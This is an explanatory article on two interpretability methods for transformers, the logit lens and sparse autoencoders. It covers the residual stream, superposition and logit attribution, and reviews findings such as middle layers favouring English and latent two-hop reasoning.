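# The logit lens and sparse autoencoders: two ways to read a transformer's hidden states

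## Hidden states, the vocabulary and features

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder are methods for reading the internal state of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers, revises those lists over dozens of layers, and converts the final lists into a prediction of the next word. The intermediate numbers have no labels. The logit lens translates them into words from the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns recurring patterns in the numbers, and someone has to work out what each pattern stands for. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this field as the study of a network's inner computations to restate them as algorithms that people can follow.

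### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and its vocabulary is a fixed list of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. An embedding table converts each token of the prompt to a vector of 2,880 numbers, and 36 layers then modify the vector at every token position, one after another. The 18 open models listed in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have between 24 and 80 layers and vectors of 2,880 to 8,192 numbers.

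Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and there are hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by adding the negative of what they take in. The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so an operation designed for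 the final hidden state will run on any earlier one, though the result may not be meaningful.

After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a prediction in three operations, for which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas. Normalisation comes first. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which the gpt-oss and Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the hidden state with a token's vector is that token's logit, a raw score with no fixed range. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into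 probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

A token whose logit is one point above another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. In the primer's example, the prompt "A report about the Impressionists" should continue with "has", not "have". The model gets this right if the hidden state at the last position has a larger dot product with the vector for "has" than with the vector for "have". Any grammatical information the model uses to choose between them must be in that hidden state before the dot products are computed.

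Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so each token's logit is a sum of contributions from the original embedding, every attention head and every MLP, provided one treats the scale factor in the final normalisation as a constant.

Training fits the embedding table to the current token and the unembedding matrix to the next one, so unembedding is not the reverse of embedding, despite its name. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is reproduce which token tends to follow which, so "Barack" should produce "Obama". Some models still use a single matrix for both jobs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *VASAE* that GPT-2-small does this, while Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices.

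### Directions instead of single numbers

Nothing in the architecture would lead a particular number in the hidden state, say the 1,507th, to track something like whether the subject is singular. One could rotate the whole residual stream and apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before, although all 2,880 numbers would be different (normalisation complicates this, and Elhage and colleagues set it aside). If the hidden state has parts with a meaning, those parts are directions, each a particular mixture of all the coordinates.

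The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property the model represents, such as "the subject is singular", and on this hypothesis every feature has a direction of its own. If features are active with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and have directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the hidden state is

$$h = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to vector, is linear.

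The best-known evidence for linear representation is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) are more reserved about this example in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, noting that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on one collection of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. Their survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers used the probes to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead, so the model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

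Language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral, so not all features are single directions. The weaker claim that some features are single directions is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues recommend tying each claim to one feature, one model, one layer and one body of text, which seems right. The theoretical results they review cover only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Nobody has a settled explanation for this difference. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) looks for one in the architecture's constraints.

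### More features than dimensions

There is more reason to expect single neurons inside an MLP to be interpretable than single coordinates of the residual stream. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change what it computes, and features may therefore line up with single neurons. This sometimes happens in image models but seems to be rare in language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

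Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain this with the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A 2,880-dimensional space can hold at most 2,880 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in that space typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2880}$, or 0.02.

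Superposition causes interference, because measuring one feature also picks up a little of every other active one. If 30 other features are active, equally strong and in random directions, the stray signal is around $\sqrt{30/2880}$, or a tenth of the real one. With 2,000 active, it would be around four fifths, and the measurement would be close to useless. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

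The 2022 experiments show the effect in a tiny network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, with a larger penalty for errors on the more important ones. When the features are always active, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. As they become rarer, it begins to store the others too, at overlapping angles. In a version with 20 features and about five dimensions, the less important features overlap first, in opposite pairs. The network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rare they are, unless it has a nonlinear last step that sets negative values to zero, which removes some of the interference.

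These are toy networks with invented features, and their designers say it is very unclear which findings carry over to real ones. But space in the residual stream is limited in real transformers too. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already added their output to the stream.

### Two dictionaries for one vector

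Anyone who wants to interpret a hidden state therefore needs a list of directions and a name for each. Every language model already contains one such list, since the unembedding matrix assigns a direction to every token. The alternative is to learn directions from a large sample of hidden states and name them afterwards. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, write both as the same operation:

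$$z = \sigma(h D)$$

Here $D$ is a dictionary with one direction per column, $z$ is the resulting list of scores, and $\sigma$ is a function applied to the scores. For the logit lens, $D$ is the unembedding matrix and $\sigma$ leaves the scores unchanged. For a sparse autoencoder, $D$ is learned during training and $\sigma$ sets all but a few scores to zero.

The logit lens needs no training data, and its entries already have names because each one is a token in the model's vocabulary. The tokeniser determines the number of entries, which for gpt-oss-120b is about 70 per dimension of the hidden state. Researchers choose the number of entries in a sparse autoencoder, and Bhalla and colleagues cite 16,000 to 65,000 for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. These entries, called latents, mean nothing to a reader until a person or another language model labels them.

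On the Impressionists prompt, a lens might rank "has", "is" and "was" at the top, and a reader could infer that the model is treating the subject as singular. A sparse autoencoder might have one latent that is active after singular subjects in general. It might also have no such latent, or one that nobody has labelled.

An autoencoder has to rebuild the hidden state from its few active latents, so training penalises whatever it leaves out. The logit lens only produces a score for each vocabulary token, so before Bhalla and colleagues could edit hidden states through it, they had to map scores back to hidden states with an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix.

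Zhang and colleagues tested whether token embeddings could replace the features an autoencoder learns. They trained autoencoders whose dictionary was the model's token embedding table, kept frozen, with at most 32 tokens active at a time. On GPT-2-small's hidden states, ordinary autoencoders of the same size scored 0.965 for explained variance, averaged over layers, and the frozen version scored −0.43. A score of 1 is perfect and, on the usual definition, 0 is no better than always guessing the average state. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.931 and −0.02. The Llama result is weaker evidence about the logit lens, because that model has a separate unembedding matrix, which the experiment did not use. In GPT-2-small the two matrices are the same, and a few dozen token directions are clearly not enough to rebuild a hidden state.

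The directions that the ordinary autoencoders learned were also far from any token. In GPT-2-small the cosine between a learned direction and its nearest token embedding was mostly 0.1 to 0.2. That is roughly chance level: among 50,257 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.15. (Token embeddings are not random directions, so this is a rough yardstick.)

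### Present, used, correctly named

Suppose we read the hidden state at some layer and find "singular subject". This could support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the information is present in the hidden state, that the model uses it to produce its output, and that "singular subject" is the right description of it.

Presence is the easiest claim to show, because it requires only that a linear reading recover the property reliably over some body of text. It is also a weak claim. In a deterministic model the whole prompt fixes every hidden state, and, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the hidden state can hold no information that the input lacked. A successful reading does show that the model has put the information into an accessible form. However, a trained probe may have learned part of the task itself. This objection does not apply to the logit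 lens, which is not trained.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of information that a network holds but does not use. A small network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and returns their sum. Its middle layer has three units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that unit's value has no effect on the output because its weight is 0.

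To show that a model uses information in its hidden state, a researcher has to intervene. Ablation removes a direction or component to see how the output changes. Steering adds a direction. Amnesic probing, described in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), removes everything in the hidden state that linearly predicts a property, to measure how much worse the model then predicts text.

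A null result from such a test is hard to interpret, because the model may still use the information in a way the intervention misses. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied models that infer a task from worked examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but interventions at a single token position transferred it in 0% of cases. Transfer did occur when the researchers intervened at nearly all positions together, so the model was using copies of the information spread over the whole prompt.

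*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that steering edits lay almost entirely outside the span of the hidden states in its evaluation sample. Positive results from such edits need careful interpretation, because they show what the model does in a state it may never reach by itself.

Even a successful intervention doesn't establish which description of a feature is correct. If removing "singular subject" and removing "the subject is the word *report*" impair the model equally, the experiment can't distinguish between the two descriptions. Automatic labels have often been unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. *Training Language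 Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and traced 43.5% of their apparent mistakes to poor reference labels, which another language model had written.

The logit lens does not need a labeller, but its names for directions are only guaranteed to be correct at the last layer. There, moving the normalised hidden state along the vector for "has" raises the logit of "has" by construction. At layer 10 of 36, the hidden state still has to pass through 26 more layers, where the same direction may have a different effect.

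## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into words

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the final one. The researcher takes the hidden state $h^{(l)}$ at layer $l$ and one token position and puts it through the model's usual output steps, which are normalisation, unembedding and softmax:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(h^{(l)})\,W_U\big)$$

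The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and sorting these gives a ranked list. A single run of the model on a prompt produces all the hidden states, so a researcher can apply the lens at every layer and position and arrange the results in a grid. Token positions usually run along the bottom and layers up the side, and each cell shows the top-ranked token. At the final layer, the lens output is the model's actual prediction, so researchers can check their code by comparing the two.

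A toy model with three-dimensional hidden states, a vocabulary of four tokens and no normalisation illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose that partway through a prompt about the capital of France, its hidden state is (2, 1, 0) at one layer and (1, 3, 0) a few layers later.

| | France | Paris | the | capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
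| Logit at (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Logit at (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

For "capital" at the earlier state, the dot product is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The top token changes from "France" to "Paris", and "capital" comes second both times only because its vector overlaps with the other two. A reader could not learn the reason from the ranked list alone.

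### Why an intermediate state is readable at all

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output as a function of the hidden state at any layer $l$. If $u^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the final logits are

$$\text{Norm}\Big(h^{(l)} + \sum_{k>l} u^{(k)}\Big)\,W_U$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. Those layers always add something, so the readout is informative only to the extent that they build on what is already there rather than rework it into a different form.

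nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous blogger who introduced the method in 2020, gave two reasons to expect each layer to build on the output of earlier layers. First, layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays where it is by default, and the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer unless training gives some reason to change them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Because of the squaring, one big change is penalized more than many small changes that add up to it. A single change of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.1. The model is therefore likely to turn its input into a prediction gradually.

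Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. A model could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 with every layer first rotating the vector in some arbitrary way, and the lens would then return gibberish. The lens therefore has to be tested on each model, and Belrose and colleagues report that it gives implausible predictions on some, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. They also restrict it mainly to models that normalise the input to each block but not the stream itself, as most current ones do. If a model normalises the stream after every block, the hidden state is no longer a simple running total.

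### The GPT-2 grids of 2020

The 2020 experiments used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main input was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. One set of grids showed the top token at every other layer. A second showed the rank, at each layer, of the model's final top token, and a third showed the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between each layer's distribution and the final one.

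The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Higher layers gave tokens of roughly the right kind, and then better ones. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" for a while and ended on a comma. The real text had "billion", so the grid correctly showed the model forming a wrong prediction.

In most cases the eventual top token already ranked high by the middle layers, even if it was not first, and nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 has a pretty good guess by then and spends the later layers refining it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter measure, which makes the process look slower. It recorded the layer after which the top token never changed again, for a 24-layer GPT-2 on 10,000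 passages from Wikipedia. The figures for the first 12 layers add up to only about 12% of passages, and in 34% the top token did not settle until the last layer. The two results are compatible, because a token can be in the top ten for many layers before it reaches first place.

Some predictions also appear only in late layers for no obvious reason. One test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 predicted "plasma" as the next word, but "plasma" reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers, even though copying the earlier phrase would have been enough.

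Nostalgebraist was most surprised by how fast the input token vanished from the lens's output. Before the first layer, the hidden state is essentially the embedding of the current token, and the lens returns that token because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. After one layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. Nostalgebraist inferred that GPT-2 immediately converts each token into a prediction and that the remaining layers operate on predictions.

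This was partly an artefact of the measurement. KL divergence is not symmetric and doesn't behave like a distance, and commenters suggested also measuring from the input. Measured that way, the jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, whereas a random token would average about 25,000. The first "plasma" was especially well preserved, which led nostalgebraist to guess that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT", from the first "GPT" in the other text, were less well preserved, which the guess doesn't explain.

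The input token doesn't disappear quickly from the readout in every model. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that it often stayed at the top for more than half of the layers. Even in GPT-2, a token that has dropped down the list may still be in the hidden state, in directions that barely affect the logits. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is one way of extracting information and may not pick up everything.

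### Crediting single components

A grid can show that "Paris" rises between layers 20 and 24 without showing which component raised it. For that, one can apply the same projection to what a single component adds. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this technique, direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens. If $c$ is the output of an attention head or MLP at the last token position, its direct contribution to the logit of token $w$ is the dot product

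$$c \cdot W_U[:,w]$$

where $W_U[:,w]$ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. In the toy model, the layers between the two states added (−1, 2, 0). Its dot products with the four token vectors are −1 for "France", 2 for "Paris", 0 for "the" and 0.5 for "capital", which is exactly how much each logit changed.

A component that raised every logit by the same amount would not change the prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also give a version for the difference between two tokens' logits. The toy update raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 relative to that of "France", from one point behind to two points ahead.

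Attention heads allow a finer split. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the contribution that comes from position $j$ is

$$a_j \, x_j W_{OV} \cdot W_U[:,w]$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight the head gives to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector it reads there, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that transforms what the head reads into what it adds. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over two parts of the prompt to compare how strongly each part pushes the model towards a given first word of the answer.

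*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the method to prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. The MLPs raised the forbidden word's logit at every late layer, most of all towards layer 27. This happened with and without the instruction, and whether or not the model went on to use the word. Attention contributions turned negative in the last layers, most clearly at layer 27. A plain logit lens would have shown only the combined effect of the MLPs and attention.

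Direct attribution credits a component only for what it contributes directly to the logit, not for information it passes to later components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct swing between two labels and 46 accounted for 80%; in SmolLM3, the numbers were 8 and 45. Many of these heads were in the last six layers and copied label information that other heads had already collected. Direct attribution can therefore mislead by understating the role of the heads that found the information.

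### Splitting the normalisation

The toy model has no final normalisation. In a real model, the scale factor in that step depends on all the components together, so their contributions can't simply be added up.

The usual solution is to run the model, note the size of the complete final state, and divide every component by that one number. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives the formula for models that use RMSNorm. With $e$ for the embedding, $a_i$ for the head outputs, $m_l$ for the MLP outputs and $\rho$ for the root mean square of their sum, the difference between the logits of two labels is

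$$\frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

The vector $w$ is exactly the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors, multiplied by the normalisation's learned scale. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does the same for LayerNorm, fixing the standard deviation at its value from the run. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it causes no trouble, but LayerNorm's learned offset adds a constant that doesn't belong to any component. In one example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions added up to within 0.04 of the true difference of 4.31 logits.

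Suppose the toy model used RMSNorm with no learned scale. The later state (1, 3, 0) has a root mean square of 1.826, so the logit for "Paris" is 3 / 1.826 = 1.643. The earlier state (2, 1, 0) contributes 1 / 1.826 = 0.548 of that, and the update contributes 2 / 1.826 = 1.095.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses a different formula that normalises each layer's output separately before unembedding it. In the toy model, this gives 0.775 for the earlier state and 1.549 for the update, which add up to 2.324, well above the true logit. The result still shows which tokens a layer promotes, but separate normalisation also scales a tiny update up to the same length as a large one, so the formula can't be used to compare how much different layers contributed.

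However, the fixed-scale method can attribute part of a logit to a layer that didn't change it, as *READ* (2026) points out in work on a video classifier. Suppose one more layer adds (0.5, 1.5, 0) to the toy state (1, 3, 0). The state becomes 50% longer but keeps its direction, so after normalisation the logit for "Paris" is still 1.643. The fixed-scale method nevertheless attributes a third of that logit to the new layer. *READ* corrects for this by using only the part of the readout direction that is perpendicular to the stream, because the logit responds only to that part. In its experiments, this removed 32–44% of the readout direction.

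*READ* averages this correction over each block's own step instead of computing it once at the final state, because the perpendicular direction shifts as the blocks change the stream. In the video model, the median block changed the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block by 97%. The fixed scale gives a correct breakdown of the logit's value, but something like the *READ* version is better for finding which components changed the logit.

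### Reading the weights

An MLP's output is itself a sum. Each neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $v_i$, its value vector, and the MLP adds up all of these vectors after multiplying each by the neuron's activation $m_i$:

$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The neuron's direct effect on token $w$ is $m_i$ times the dot product of $v_i$ with the token's vector. Only $m_i$ depends on the prompt, so Geva and colleagues could rank the vocabulary for each value vector without running the model. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens.

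To test how typical this was, Geva and colleagues gave graduate students the top 30 tokens for ten randomly chosen value vectors from each layer and asked them to find patterns covering at least four tokens. In a 12-layer GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The difference is clear, but the results for random vectors show that people also find themes in lists that have none. Geva and colleagues think the true share is higher, because the annotators saw the tokens without any context.

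The complete output of an MLP was much harder to read than the individual value vectors that make it up. In GPT-2, only 11.8% of the output's top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 36.7% for individual value vectors, not counting patterns of punctuation and very common words.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the lists predict what the vectors do. They picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a high value while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors that an automatic filter had rated as non-toxic reduced the share only to 52.7%, which suggests that the specific content of the lists mattered.

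When the lens is applied to weights, there is no final hidden state to take a normalisation scale from. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) leave normalisation out, arguing that it changes a vector's length and not its direction. That is true of the division, which cannot reorder the tokens, but LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale, and both of these can reorder them. A check by Geva and colleagues justifies the omission better. They compared each value vector's top 30 tokens with and without LayerNorm, and the average overlap was 64.5% of the combined list, or 23 to 24 shared tokens out of 30. Dar and colleagues do apply LayerNorm to hidden states, because it makes the results more readable.

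Dar and colleagues extended the projection to the rest of the weights. An attention head's matrix $W_{OV}$ turns one hidden-state vector into another, so they multiplied it by token vectors on both sides. This scores every pair of tokens by how much attending to the first promotes the second. GPT-2's vocabulary makes about 2.5 billion pairs per head, and they looked at the 50 highest-scoring. Some heads paired words by gender, others by geography, and others joined fragments of words.

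They chose these heads by hand from the 384 in GPT-2 medium, so the examples don't show how common readable heads are. The MLP examples were also selected. Each MLP neuron has a key vector, which determines what it responds to, and the paper's examples of matching keys and values come from the roughly 5% of neurons whose key and value lists, of 100 tokens each, overlapped by at least 15%.

In a more informative experiment, Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and projected the difference onto the vocabulary. Words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" came up often, but only in the matrices that read from the residual stream or process what a head has read. This is odd, because the case for a vocabulary projection is strongest for the matrices that write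 to the residual stream. It may be because a classifier replaced the model's unembedding matrix during this training, so nothing pushed the model's outputs towards token directions.

If weights and hidden states can be expressed in terms of tokens, then two models with the same vocabulary should be partly interchangeable. Dar and colleagues converted hidden states from GPT-2 medium into token scores, converted those scores into the hidden-state coordinates of the smaller GPT-2, and passed the results to the smaller model's layers for classifying reviews, with no further training. In three of 11 runs, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other eight, it did not do significantly better than guessing.

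## What the logit lens has shown about how models compute

### English in the middle layers

Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, yet the model can translate a French word into Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* to find out whether the model goes through English when it does this.

Their translation prompts gave four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. All 139 Chinese test words and their English translations were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary, so the researchers could compare the probability of the correct Chinese token, here 花, with that of "flower" at each layer.

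On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither token had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English token then rose sharply, and the Chinese one overtook it near the end. The pattern was the same in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 80 layers, the English token led from layer 41 to layer 70 on the translation task, and the Chinese token led in the last ten layers.

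Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language but are closer to English words, because the model saw so much English in training. On this account, the model need not work out the answer in English and translate it at the end. They measured how closely the hidden state aligns with token vectors in general, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so much of a middle-layer state lies in directions that barely affect the readout.

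The lens may also exaggerate the role of English. It can only return tokens, so a language-neutral concept will appear as the nearest word, which in Llama-2 will usually be English. The tokeniser seems to contribute too. All the Chinese test words had their own tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words did. On the repetition task, the probability of English rose before that of French, German or Russian, while the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English.

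Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens, which the next section describes, because it would have hidden the evidence they were looking for. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction, so it would have learned to turn an English-like state into the Chinese answer.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with different training languages, using ordinary text from Wikipedia. When Llama-3 processed Chinese, the English translation of the next token ranked above the Chinese token from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, whose training data is mostly Chinese, Chinese dominated the middle layers when the model processed English. In BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

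But BLOOM's hidden states for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were still more alike than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This comparison doesn't involve the vocabulary, so the objection about English tokens doesn't apply. The most plausible explanation is that the models share representations across languages, and that the lens decodes them into tokens from whichever language dominated training.

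Wu and colleagues call this shared space a semantic hub and argue that it extends beyond human languages. They also edited hidden states, mostly using directions derived from English words, to test whether the space affects what models do.

| Input | What they read | What their edits did |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | For Chinese text, the English translation of the next token was ahead until the last layers | The English words "Good" and "Bad" steered sentiment about as well as words in the text's own language |
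| Sums such as "4=1+3" | The number word and the numeral were about equally likely until around layer 25 | Up to 90% or more of 846 sums changed as intended |
| Python code | "and" was more likely than the actual next token at commas in lists, until the last layers | Up to 67% of 159 calls to the function "range" gained a start value |
| Plain-coloured images | The nearest token was the name of the colour up to about 20% of the time | Over 80% of 48 edits at the best layer made the model report the new colour |
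| Sound clips | Hidden states for a clip resembled those for its label | Animal names shifted the answer to whether the animal was a mammal |

The arithmetic test is the most convincing. Wu and colleagues took hidden states from English phrases that call for "two" or "three" as the next word, and added the difference between those states to the hidden state at the plus sign in "4=1+3". The model wrote 2 instead of 3, then added "+1" to make the sum correct. The edit did not specify the extra "+1", so the model must have used the altered value in its calculation.

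Wendler and colleagues based their main finding on reading hidden states without editing them. The edits by Wu and colleagues add causal evidence that directions derived from English affect how models handle other languages, sums and code. But a language-neutral representation could respond to the same edits, so they don't show that a model passes through English when its hidden states aren't edited.

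*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) concludes, partly from lens readings of Llama-3.1-70B writing French, that models make semantic decisions in a space close to English whatever the input and output languages. It also reports that non-lexical words, roughly grammatical words such as "the" and "of", are an exception and do not go through English. This exception counts against the idea that the model composes a whole English sentence and then translates it.

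### The unspoken step in a two-hop question

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, and his name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" represents him (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024). Their recall score, $R(h)$, is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of his name.

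The score is hard to interpret by itself, so they checked whether it was higher for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for "the singer of 'Thriller'". They ran 45,595 prompts, covering 52 types of question, through three Llama-2 models. At the best layer, the score was higher for the correct description in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% by chance. When they changed the relation instead of the song, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63% and 76%.

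The smaller model's 71% comes from its last layer, where the lens output is the model's prediction of the next word. Later token positions can't read from the last layer, so this peak can't be a step towards the answer. The results from earlier layers are more relevant but weaker.

To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues moved the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

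$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha \nabla_h R(h)$$

They then checked whether a very small move of this kind brought the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did so in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, compared with the expected 50% for an untrained model. So although larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity, they did not use it any better. Results were much stronger for some types of question, such as those about the president of the country with a given anthem, where the figure was above 80% at all three model sizes.

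The intervention supports a causal link, though a modest one on average. It tests only whether a tiny change helps or hurts, so it doesn't measure how much of the answer depends on the bridge entity.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied the order of the two steps. They read the entities mainly with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt, where the model names and describes what the state represents. On questions that the 40-layer Llama-2-13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, at the end of its description. The final answer became readable at layer 16.9 on average, at the end of the prompt. This supports the expected order, although they could read the bridge entity at the end of its description in only 49% of these cases.

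The logit lens would have placed both steps in much later layers. In the early layers, the bridge entity was not among the top tokens even when Patchscopes recovered it. When Biran and colleagues projected the outputs of individual MLPs onto the vocabulary, the model's answer first became the top token at layer 33.1 on average, 16 layers after Patchscopes had found it. Patchscopes had more chances to succeed, because the researchers inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. Still, a word may become the lens's top token well after the layer where the model computed it. Researchers have also used the Jacobian lens, one of the corrected lenses in the next section, to read intermediate concepts that don't appear in the model's output.

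Biran and colleagues then tested whether models get some questions wrong because they identify the bridge entity only after the computation has passed the layers that store facts about it. They took a hidden state from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt, so the model could process it again. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong although it could answer both halves separately. Depending on the model and the position, some choice of layers produced the correct answer in 32–66% of cases.

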